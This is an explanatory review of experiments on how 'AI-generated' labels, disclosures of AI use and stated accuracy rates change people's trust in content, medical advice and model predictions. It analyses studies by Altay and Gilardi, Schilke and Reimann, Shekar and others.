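Labels do reduce persuasion in some settings. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The source probably matters more for health claims because most readers find them hard to check. The label worked against calibration here, since it weakened messages meant to correct false beliefs.

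The American result is harder to judge by that standard. The researchers had removed factual errors from the messages, so it was not a failure that they still persuaded people. But the result does suggest that a label would offer little protection against an equally well-argued false message.

### An experiment in which the label raised belief in false posts

A 2026 paper on an experiment in China reported that labelling posts as AI-generated lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones, which is worse than a uniform shift. The 433 participants rated the credibility of eight popular-science posts from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written all eight, on food safety and disease prevention, in the style of Weibo, a social media platform similar to X. Four posts were accurate and four repeated rumours that a fact-checking site had debunked. A random selection carried a red notice stating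 that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI".

Their regression coefficients are enough to calculate the four average ratings. Compared with a true post with the label, a true post without it rates 0.209 points higher, and a false post with it rates 0.087 points higher. A false post without the label rates 0.626 points lower, which is the sum of those two differences and an interaction term of −0.922.

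| | Without label | With label | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 3.84 | 3.63 | −0.21 |
| False posts | 3.00 | 3.71 | +0.71 |
| True minus false | 0.84 | −0.09 | |

The averages in the table are approximate because calculating them required assuming that the researchers numbered the categories for topic, age, education and gender from 1 upwards. A different numbering would move all four averages up or down by the same amount, so the differences between them would not change. These differences agree with the study's separate significance tests.

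The coefficients support the claim that the label moved belief in true and false posts in opposite directions. They don't show that people came to believe false posts more than true ones, because the difference of 0.09 between the labelled posts is not statistically significant. Participants could tell true posts from false ones reasonably well without the label, but not at all with it.

The researchers propose that the label makes readers think of AI as objective, which raises their ratings of false claims, and also as cold and unaccountable, which lowers their ratings of true ones. This explanation requires one label to have two opposite effects. A simpler possibility is that the label made people unsure, so they moved all their ratings towards the middle of the scale.

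The way the researchers selected the posts makes this plausible. They tested 16 drafts on 50 people and kept false posts only if their average credibility rating was between 1.5 and 2.5, and true posts only if it was above 3.5. Because they assigned the label at random, this selection cannot by itself make labelled posts score differently from unlabelled ones. But it does give ratings more room to move in one direction than the other. A false post rated 2 can fall by one point and rise by three, while a true post rated 4 can rise by one and fall by three. Anything that made people answer more cautiously or less attentively would therefore raise the ratings of false posts and lower those of true ones.

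However, the rebuilt averages only partly fit this explanation. The ratings do converge, but at about 3.7, well above the midpoint of 3. Unlabelled false posts were already at about 3.0 in the main experiment, higher than the pretest would suggest, so a retreat to the midpoint would have left them there. Perhaps participants gave labelled posts whatever credibility they gave AI in general and paid less attention to the content. The results by attitude fit this reading, because people who thought less of AI also found both true and false labelled posts less credible. On food safety, the label raised the credibility of false posts by 1.42 points among people with relatively favourable views of AI and by 0.69 among people with relatively negative ones. It lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.19 and 0.44 points respectively.

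This one result is weak evidence. The experiment used only four false posts, and judging from the figures for each topic, the label raised credibility by about 1.05 points for the two on food but only about 0.37 for the two on disease. The average rise of 0.71 points is 18% of the scale's range, several times larger than the effects that Altay and Gilardi or Wang and colleagues found, and in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest China's more favourable attitudes to AI as an explanation, but they ran the experiment only in China.

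An American experiment with a similar design did not find the same collapse. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw all the comments with the same label or with no label. Sound comments averaged about 3.84 out of 5, with little difference between labels. Fallacious ones averaged 2.40 without a label and 2.53 when labelled as written by AI, so people distinguished good arguments from bad about equally well in both cases.

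The label "written by human" made readers distinguish less between sound and fallacious comments. Fallacious comments with this label scored 3.35, which cut the gap between the two kinds from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. "Written by human with AI assistance" had almost the same effect. People in these two groups also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically. A platform that certifies human-made content instead of labelling AI content could therefore make its readers more gullible.

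### Labels about process and labels about harm

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two purposes a label can serve. A process label tells people how content was made, for example that it was "generated using artificial intelligence". A harm label warns people that the content could mislead them. A cartoon made with AI would get only a process label. An old photograph with a false caption might need a harm label even though no AI was involved.

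They tested both kinds in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants first reported how likely they were to share the post or respond to it in other ways. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's central claim.

Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. The difference between "AI-generated" and "false" was not statistically reliable. The second experiment systematically combined process and harm wording, and a label describing the image as both AI-generated and misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The combined effects were no larger than the sum of the separate ones and, if anything, tended to be smaller.

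However, "AI-generated" on its own had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment in either experiment. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all made people less willing to share. Apparently some people will share an image they know is artificial, perhaps because it amuses them. Participants were stating their intentions while looking at a single post, and some said they had not noticed the label at first. More people would miss it in a busy feed.

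Every image in these experiments was misleading, so less belief was always an improvement. The experiments therefore can't show how the labels would affect belief in harmless or accurate images. The results for images are still easier to defend than those for text, because an image's origin can bear on whether its claim is true. An AI-generated picture of a politician being arrested, unlike a photograph, is not evidence of an arrest, so readers who believed the claim because of the picture have good reason to believe it less once they learn that AI made it. By contrast, a headline that ChatGPT has written from an accurate article is as true as the article.

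Other experiments with images suggest that viewers do not always draw this conclusion. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments on political images, in which both correct and incorrect labels changed people's beliefs about whether a human had made the image, but not their beliefs about whether it was true or their willingness to engage with it. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* compares AI labels with community notes, which are corrections that users write. It found limited effects overall, but for images about immigration the notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views.

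A harm label can depend on whether the content is true, so it lowers belief mainly in false content, provided that whoever applies it is usually right. A process label does this only to the extent that AI-generated content is false more often than other content. That may be true for some platforms or topics and not others, and it will change as more people use AI for ordinary writing.

### What labels do to unlabelled content

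Labels can also affect posts that don't carry them. In earlier research on fact-checking, marking some false stories as false made people more likely to believe unmarked ones. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, note that it happened even when participants had been told how the labelling worked. Wittenberg and colleagues warn of a similar "implied authenticity" effect, in which people assume an image without an AI label is real.

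This inference is reasonable up to a point. Suppose that 50 of every 100 images in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 30 of them. Of the 70 images without a label, 20 are AI-generated, or 29%. A viewer who would otherwise have given any image a 50% chance of being AI-generated is right to be less suspicious of an unlabelled one. But viewers will trust unlabelled images too much if they overestimate how many AI images the platform catches. If they think it catches 95%, they will expect only about 5% of unlabelled images to be AI-generated. People who want to deceive also have the most reason to avoid detection, so the AI images that escape labelling may be more harmful than the ones that are labelled.

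So far, experiments have found little sign of the effect with AI labels. Altay and Gilardi looked for it in two experiments. In the second, they told participants that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled, which should have increased trust in the rest. Unlabelled headlines gained only 0.04 points on a 6-point scale, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*It Works When It Works* offers a reason why the total effect might be close to zero. Seeing labelled AI images made people more inclined to think a later, unlabelled AI image was human-made, but also more sceptical in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, either effect could outweigh the other on a real platform. A feed with few labels might mostly reassure people, while one full of labels might make them doubt real photographs. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

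Mislabeling is a more immediate problem. Software that detects AI text or images makes mistakes, and Altay and Gilardi found that human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated lost as much credibility as correctly labeled AI-written ones. True headlines lost, if anything, slightly more credibility than false ones.

### How much the effects vary

In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment pooled experiments on AI-generated misinformation. Its main results, reported in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, draw on 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. On average, labels made content modestly less credible, but their effects varied widely with the medium, the label's design and the setting. The panel advises against relying on labels alone.

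*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, by two of the panel's scientists (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), adds that a poorly designed label can have no effect or even backfire. Giving people information before they saw misleading content worked more consistently, lowering the content's credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. This information included short explanations of how AI systems generate text and reminders that these systems make errors. Most of the studies took place in the United States and Western Europe, under controlled conditions that may not resemble scrolling through a feed.

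The panel's averages describe belief in misinformation, so they leave open how much labels also reduce belief in accurate content.

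## People who say that they used AI in their work

Unlike a label on a headline, a professor's statement that AI graded students' essays describes the person as well as the work, so students may change their minds about both the grades and the professor. Some organisations now require such statements, for example in academic research. In most experiments, being honest about AI use in this way has lowered trust.

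### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations that either disclosed using AI or did not. The tasks included writing emails and application letters, estimating tax refunds and designing graphics. More than 5,000 people took part, among them students, legal analysts and hiring managers. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not.

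A university news article, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports how much disclosure lowered trust in three scenarios. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. These percentages are differences in average ratings, not the share of people who stopped trusting.

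The grading experiment also included a professor who had help from a human teaching assistant. Students trusted that professor more than the one who used AI, according to Glessmer's (2025) blog post about the paper. Delegating the grading therefore does not alone explain why they trusted the professor who used AI less.

Schilke and Reimann tried to remove the penalty with softer wordings, such as saying that AI only did the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. For news headlines, by contrast, explaining that AI had only polished the text removed the label's effect. The penalty in their studies also persisted whether or not participants already knew about the AI, and whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A disclosure that everyone has to make reveals little about the speaker's character, so the result for mandatory disclosure suggests that people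 react mainly to the use of AI, which the disclosure brings to their attention.

The penalty was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Part of the penalty may therefore be a judgement about the quality of the work, which better information could correct. However, people who think AI is accurate may also differ from others in many other ways, so persuading someone that AI is accurate might not restore their trust.

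Studies differ on whether experience with AI reduces the penalty for disclosing its use. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, Schilke and Reimann write that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it did so. But *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), which analysed 990 evaluations of writing, found milder reactions among readers who understood AI better. It also found that disclosure did the most damage in social and interpersonal writing, where readers felt AI made the message less sincere.

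### Disclosure and exposure

People are trusted even less when someone else reveals their AI use, for example by running their work through an AI detector, than when they disclose it themselves. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports a related trade-off from an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. Disclosing AI use from the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of its information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source much less.

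This gives people a selfish reason to be honest, but only if others are likely to find out. Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust by a certain amount and being exposed lowers it by twice as much. Someone who cares only about being trusted would then do better to hide their AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. That chance may often be low, because Long's participants did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages unless someone told them about it.

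Schilke and Reimann advise organisations that require disclosure to enforce the rule, possibly with AI detectors. Without enforcement, people who honestly disclose their AI use lose trust, while those who hide it usually don't. But someone whom a detector wrongly flags for using AI might lose more trust than someone who admits to using it.

### The legitimacy explanation

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that others see the person's conduct as less proper for the setting. People expect a professor to read essays and a designer to design. When they learn that someone has departed from these expectations by using AI, they become more cautious about relying on that person.

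Algorithm aversion alone does not explain the penalty. According to the passages that Glessmer quotes, participants trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI doing the same task alone. Fear of the AI's errors cannot easily explain that, since a person can catch some of them. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the person's role is unclear, whereas an AI working alone is doing what people expect of it.

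A follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), divides legitimacy into three perceptions: typicality (whether the person is doing the job the way people normally do it), commitment (whether they are putting in effort and taking responsibility) and authenticity (whether the work sincerely reflects their own judgement). Schilke and Reimann propose that disclosure first makes the person's conduct seem atypical, which leads others to question the person's commitment and authenticity and then to trust them less.

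They tested this on 94 people, who imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Participants then rated the director on the three perceptions and on trust, such as whether they would give him a critical task without being able to monitor him. Disclosure lowered average trust from 2.81 to 2.38, a 15% drop (d = 0.46). The estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants, and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the drop of roughly 0.04 to 0.82 points. A supplementary experiment found the same pattern.

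Ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity also fell, and the statistical links between them fit the proposed sequence. But Schilke and Reimann measured these perceptions without varying them independently, so their results cannot establish which perception causes which. People might have lost trust in the director first and then rated him lower on everything else. People also particularly want personal attention in a dismissal letter, so the same explanation may not hold for a spreadsheet.

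Their written interviews add little support. The researchers asked 130 people about an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and followed up with the 76 who found this inappropriate. Those people mostly mentioned typicality when asked about one kind of legitimacy, commitment when asked about another and authenticity when asked about the third. But the questions had already defined these kinds of legitimacy in terms such as "common practice" and "sincere", which encouraged those answers.

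If the reaction begins with surprise at an unusual practice, the penalty for disclosing AI use should shrink as that use becomes routine, and figures from 2025 may already overstate it.

### Whether people deserve the loss of trust

These experiments measure trust in a person, mostly in imagined situations, and do not test whether that person's work is worse. A professor who uses AI for grading may deserve less trust if they accept its grades without looking at them, or more if their grading becomes more consistent. To find out whether disclosure calibrates trust, researchers would have to vary both the disclosure and the quality of the work, and see whether people penalise bad AI-assisted work more than good.

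In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) found a penalty for using AI even when the quality of the work was the same. They had people count small pictures in five grids, in some cases with the option of looking up an AI's answer. They then told 491 British adults about workers who had all scored full marks and earned a £1 bonus. These adults could spend up to 40p of their own money to reduce a worker's bonus by 5p for each penny spent, and gained nothing by doing so.

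Participants destroyed an average of 10% of the bonus of workers without access to AI, and 36% of the bonus of workers who had used it on all five grids. The AI users' work was just as good, so quality cannot explain the difference. Participants may have thought it unfair to earn the same money for less effort. That is a judgement about what someone deserves, not necessarily a mistake about how reliable they are. Effort also matters unusually much in this task, because anyone who looks up the answer does none of the work.

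Niszczota and Grützner also compared AI use that participants could verify with use that workers reported themselves. Workers who reported no use lost 11.5% of their bonus, compared with 9.7% for workers whose non-use was verifiable. This suggests that people are slightly suspicious of workers who deny using AI. Workers who reported full use lost 32%, compared with 36% for workers whose full use was verifiable, so honesty may have slightly reduced their penalty.

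### Workers who know that an evaluator is watching

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the work in advance and studied how others reacted to it. Outside the laboratory, people who expect a bad reaction can change how they work. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. The workers chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their choice. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

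A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of further work at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

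| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Making reliance visible led to about four fewer switches and nearly three fewer right answers per 100 images. Workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Both groups would have scored 85% by always accepting the AI's answer, so workers were already relying on it too little, and making their reliance visible led them to rely on it even less.

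Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible did not become better at choosing when to follow it. Almog simulated a uniform drop in switching by randomly cancelling 14% of the switches in the private group. This cut that group's gain from the AI's help from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points that workers gained when their reliance was visible.

Almog's model shows why a sensible worker might knowingly give a worse answer. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer when the AI is more likely to be right, which in this case is when the worker is less than 85% sure. If evaluators also deduct points for switching, that threshold falls by the deduction as a fraction of the credit for a right answer.

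To estimate the deduction, Almog had 93 of the rehired workers rate other workers' records and paid them partly according to how accurate a chosen worker was. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. With that deduction, the threshold in the model falls from 85% to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure would then keep their own answer, even though the AI in the model is 25 points more likely to be right. The workers could only guess at the deduction when they did the task, but their own ratings suggest they were right to expect one.

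The raters' preference has some basis. Of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably gave better first answers, which would matter in a job without AI. But the raters were choosing people for a job with the same AI, which was more accurate than any of the workers alone.

Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible, telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record. They held back just as much as the other half from using the AI. Some said that knowing about their record only raised the specialist's expectations.

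Almog also let workers choose a trait to emphasise in public feedback. When the feedback would also report their AI use, 26% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12% otherwise. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy AI use will look like a lack of that confidence. But the instructions had warned them that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which may have encouraged the choice.

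Making AI use visible may have different effects among colleagues. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), an experiment with imagined work situations, found that using AI made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, but that visibility may have partly prevented this.

Almog suggests making individual decisions to use AI less visible to evaluators. An employer who can measure accuracy could show evaluators only the accuracy, as in the private group. Students and clients often cannot measure the quality of the work they receive, so they have more reason to ask how someone produced it.

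## Medical advice attributed to a doctor, an AI or both

Patients usually cannot judge the quality of medical advice, and a mistake can harm them far more than a badly graded essay would. In experiments, people have discounted sound medical answers because a label mentioned AI, but they have also trusted poor AI answers about as much as a doctor's.

### Sound advice with an AI label

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four short exchanges between a patient and an online medical service. The topics were giving up smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (a fear of situations that are hard to escape). Everyone read the same answers, but the stated author was a doctor, an AI, or an AI together with a doctor. The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The second had 1,230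 participants from the United Kingdom, representative of the country's population in age, gender and ethnicity.

In the first study, participants rated the answers as less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathetic (d = 0.27) when the label named an AI instead of a doctor. The label did not affect how easy they found the answers to understand, so they did not rate AI lower on everything. The second study found the same pattern, and its participants were also less willing to follow the advice when AI was involved (d of at least 0.31).

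Crediting a doctor alongside the AI did not improve people's ratings of the advice. In the first study, answers attributed to both scored 0.29 standard deviations lower for reliability and 0.26 lower for empathy than answers attributed to a doctor alone, and no better than answers attributed to AI alone. In the second study, people were told that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answers, but they trusted these answers no more than those attributed to the chatbot alone.

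Only the label crediting both a doctor and an AI was true. ChatGPT had drafted every answer, and a doctor had then edited it, added information and checked its accuracy. People who read the true label trusted the answers less than people who were wrongly told that a doctor had written them. Since all the answers were sound, any drop in willingness to follow them moved people towards under-reliance.

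It is less clear whether this would change what patients do. Participants in the second study could save a link to the fictitious service, and 19.3% did so when the label named a doctor, 18.5% when it named an AI and 22.9% when it named both. These differences were not statistically significant, but saving a link does not commit anyone to following advice. The study also excluded 137 people who could not correctly name the source at the end. Patients who pay that little attention to a label would presumably react to it less.

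Using AI can also hurt the doctor's own reputation, which may be why a doctor's involvement adds so little. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 when there was no mention of AI, 3.66 when the doctor used AI for administration and 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. The ratings for the two uses did not differ significantly, although only diagnosis affects the medical advice.

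The public health messages in Long's experiment were also sound. They were real posts about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had helped to make them, so the AI labels were false and the quality of the posts did not vary with the label. The AI labels lowered credibility by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale. "Edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI", which suggests that a brief mention of human involvement does not reassure people.

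The reported 17% loss of information appears to be a fall in the odds of answering a question correctly, which is a smaller effect than it sounds. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, and cutting those odds by 17% would lower that to roughly 76%. The badge itself probably didn't distract people, because those who saw a similar badge denying any use of AI learned as much as those who saw none.

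### Poor answers that readers trust

All the answers in those experiments were good. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also tested low-accuracy answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 pat’ questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four doctors judged the accuracy of the AI's answers, rating 56% high and 44% low. Their experiments used 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and each participant saw ten at random.

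In the first experiment, 98 people guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers and for low-accuracy AI answers, and 53% of the time for high-accuracy AI answers, all close to chance. They were about equally confident when right and when wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 other people rated the answers without any label.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
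|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People trusted the low-accuracy answers slightly less than the high-accuracy ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were about equally willing to act on both. Participants were imagining themselves as the patient, so their willingness to act is a stated intention, and someone with real symptoms might be more careful.

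The evidence that people trusted bad advice is weaker than it looks, because the grading was harsh. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the doctors chose "maybe" or worse, and "maybe" meant only that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. The doctors also knew an AI had written the answers. When six other doctors graded the same material without knowing the source, the AI's answers averaged 8.11 out of 9 for accuracy and the doctors' answers averaged 8.24, which is not a significant difference. Three of the original graders, who knew the source, gave the AI's answers 7.00 and the doctors' answers 8.12. Some of the answers that participants "wrongly" trusted may therefore have been reasonable ones that doctors marked down because an AI wrote them.

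Some AI answers clearly contradicted the doctor, however. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that it might, but that this was not guaranteed. The doctor said no, because the trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. Both answers sound plausible to someone who has never heard of the condition. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but that does not make the remaining ones easier to spot.

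### The same text under a true and a false label

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the actual author and the label separately. In their online study, 142 people read health information written by professionals or by GPT-4 and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Each person saw some answers labelled as human and others as AI. Half the labels were false, and nobody warned the participants.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
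|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The AI label lowered the score of the professionals' text by 0.25 points and of GPT-4's text by 0.20. The actual author mattered less, with GPT-4's text scoring 0.06 to 0.11 points higher than the professionals' text. Participants who explained their preferences said that AI wrote more simply and clearly, but that human professionals had experience, empathy and a duty not to misinform.

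The answers were meant to be equal in quality. Two researchers compared each of GPT-4's answers with the professional one and removed any that were harmful or off topic. The small preference for GPT-4's text is therefore not evidence of over-reliance, and the experiment could not test whether people notice errors.

In a second study, Sun and colleagues recorded the eye movements, pupil size, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature of 40 people as they read in a laboratory. Software trained on these signals could tell high trust from low trust with 73% accuracy and AI-written text from human-written text with 65% accuracy. It identified AI-written text more accurately than Shekar's participants did, although the texts were different. Such software might one day detect that a patient trusts an answer, but these signals have not been shown to indicate whether the answer is trustworthy.

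### Why people can make both mistakes at once

A source label affects trust through what readers already believe about doctors and AI. The text also affects trust, and although readers can tell whether it is clearly written, they mostly can't judge its medical accuracy. In Shekar's second experiment, people found the AI's answers much easier to understand than the doctors', some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. That may explain why even the low-accuracy AI answers did well.

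Readers also judge advice by whether it fits their expectations. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of it was accurate but surprising, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People found surprising advice less credible than intuitive advice, especially about chest pain, and this affected credibility about as much as the stated source did, or more. Caution about chest pain is sensible, since overlooking a heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. But the tendency to trust intuitive advice would also lead people to accept an intuitive answer that is wrong.

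The effect of the source label also varied between readers. People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Changing the label from "nurse" to "AI" could therefore raise their trust, again with the same advice.

A third experiment by Shekar and colleagues shows both mistakes side by side. They told 100 people that all ten answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a "doctor assisted by AI", whoever had really written them. The last label was never true, while the other two were true for some answers and false for others. These are the average trust ratings:

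| Actual answer | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

Accurately labeling the better AI answers as "AI" instead of "doctor" lowered trust in them by 0.45 points. The worse AI answers still scored 3.93 out of 5 under the "AI" label and were judged valid in 88% of ratings, so the drop in trust was far too small to protect people from bad advice, even though it was large enough to hurt good advice.

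Labels that mentioned AI may even have made readers less discriminating. People trusted the better AI answers more than the worse ones by 0.46 points under the false label "doctor", but by only 0.17 under "AI" and 0.09 under "doctor assisted by AI". This finding is tentative because only about 33 people saw each label, and the researchers tested the better and worse answers separately without testing whether the label's effect differed between them. Only two of the experiment's 24 tests for a label effect were significant, both for trustworthiness. No label detectably changed people's willingness to follow the advice.

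### What a doctor's review would have to mean

One remedy is to have a doctor check the AI's answers and tell patients so. Surveys suggest that patients would welcome this. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that 3,000 American adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI when a clinician was present. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about documents for clinical trials, patients trusted humans working alone most and AI working alone least.

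The experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Shekar found no such benefit from naming both. People may value supervision when a survey draws their attention to it, but mainly notice the word "AI" in a short label. A fuller description might work better. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) found that information about professional oversight was among the kinds that raised trust most, while details of how developers had validated the system mattered less. This is a problem for calibration, because patients respond more to being told that someone is checking than to evidence that the checks work.

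A doctor reviewing an AI's drafts can rely on the AI too much or too little, much as a participant in a judge-adviser experiment can. If 90 of 100 drafts are right, a doctor who corrects eight of the ten wrong drafts and spoils none of the right ones raises the total to 98. One who corrects only two raises it to 92, and one who corrects two but spoils five lowers it to 87, which is worse than no review. All three could truthfully label every answer "reviewed by a doctor". As with a warning to users, the better the AI, the more selective the review has to be.

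Real checking by a human can remove many errors. It cut clinically significant errors in notes that software wrote from speech from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to the review *For the record*. But clinicians checking notes of their own consultations know what was said, and even they may struggle to notice what a draft leaves out. A doctor who sees only a stranger's question and a fluent answer has less to compare the answer with. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in real-world pilots edited nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them. They evidently did more than click "approve", although the number of edits does not show how many errors they caught.

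Source labels also affect reviewers. The doctors in Shekar's study rated AI answers lower when they knew the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at guessing who had written psychological advice, and they gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. A reviewer who distrusts everything from an AI might correct more faulty drafts but also introduce errors into more sound ones.

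The label "reviewed by a doctor" would deserve the extra trust only if a doctor with the relevant knowledge had read that answer, compared it with the patient's question and records, and been free to change it. The service would also need to know how well its reviewers perform. It could plant known errors and omissions in some drafts, mix them with sound ones, and, before any of these drafts reaches a patient, count how many of these flaws the reviewers correct and how many sound drafts they make worse.

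If every answer is labelled "reviewed by a doctor", the label cannot help patients choose between answers, though a confidence score or an admission of doubt might. Labelling only the reviewed answers would let patients tell them apart from the rest, but it could mislead them. Suppose that a clinic sends only its difficult questions to doctors, and that review raises the accuracy of those answers from 80% to 94%, while the AI alone gets 98% of the routine ones right. The labelled answers would still be more likely to be wrong than the unlabelled ones, even though review had made them much more accurate.

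## Accuracy rates: what people are told and what they see

Unlike labels such as "AI" or "reviewed by a doctor", a success rate shows people how often the answers are right. People can be told this rate (stated accuracy) or see it for themselves once they learn the right answers (observed accuracy). In experiments, observed accuracy has changed behaviour far more than stated accuracy. This is a problem for designers because people who consult an AI often never learn the right answer.

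### A stated rate, then a track record

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect people's trust in it, using data from real speed-dating events. The 1,994 participants, recruited online, each judged 40 cases. For each case, they read about someone and that person's date, predicted whether the person would want to see the date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, while others saw no figure.

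All these figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those success rates on 500 other cases. But on the 40 cases in the experiment, the four models made identical predictions and were right 80% of the time. Any difference between the groups therefore came only from the figure each group was told.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people told that a model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people given a lower figure or none. Their final answers matched the model's in about 80% of cases, compared with roughly 75% for people given no figure. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made little difference compared with no figure.

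After 20 cases, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was 80%. Before the screen, the accuracy they had been told the model had explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. Afterward, it explained about 1.4%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference before or after the screen.

In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues told 757 people that the model was 60% or 90% accurate and also varied its track record. Participants who then learned that it had got only 55% of the first 20 cases right followed it about equally often whichever rate they had been told. Among those who learned that it had got all 20 right, people told 90% still relied on it more than people told 60%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's score on the first 20 cases but kept its later predictions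 the same for everyone. People followed the model more afterwards when that score was higher, whether the stated rate was 50% or 90%.

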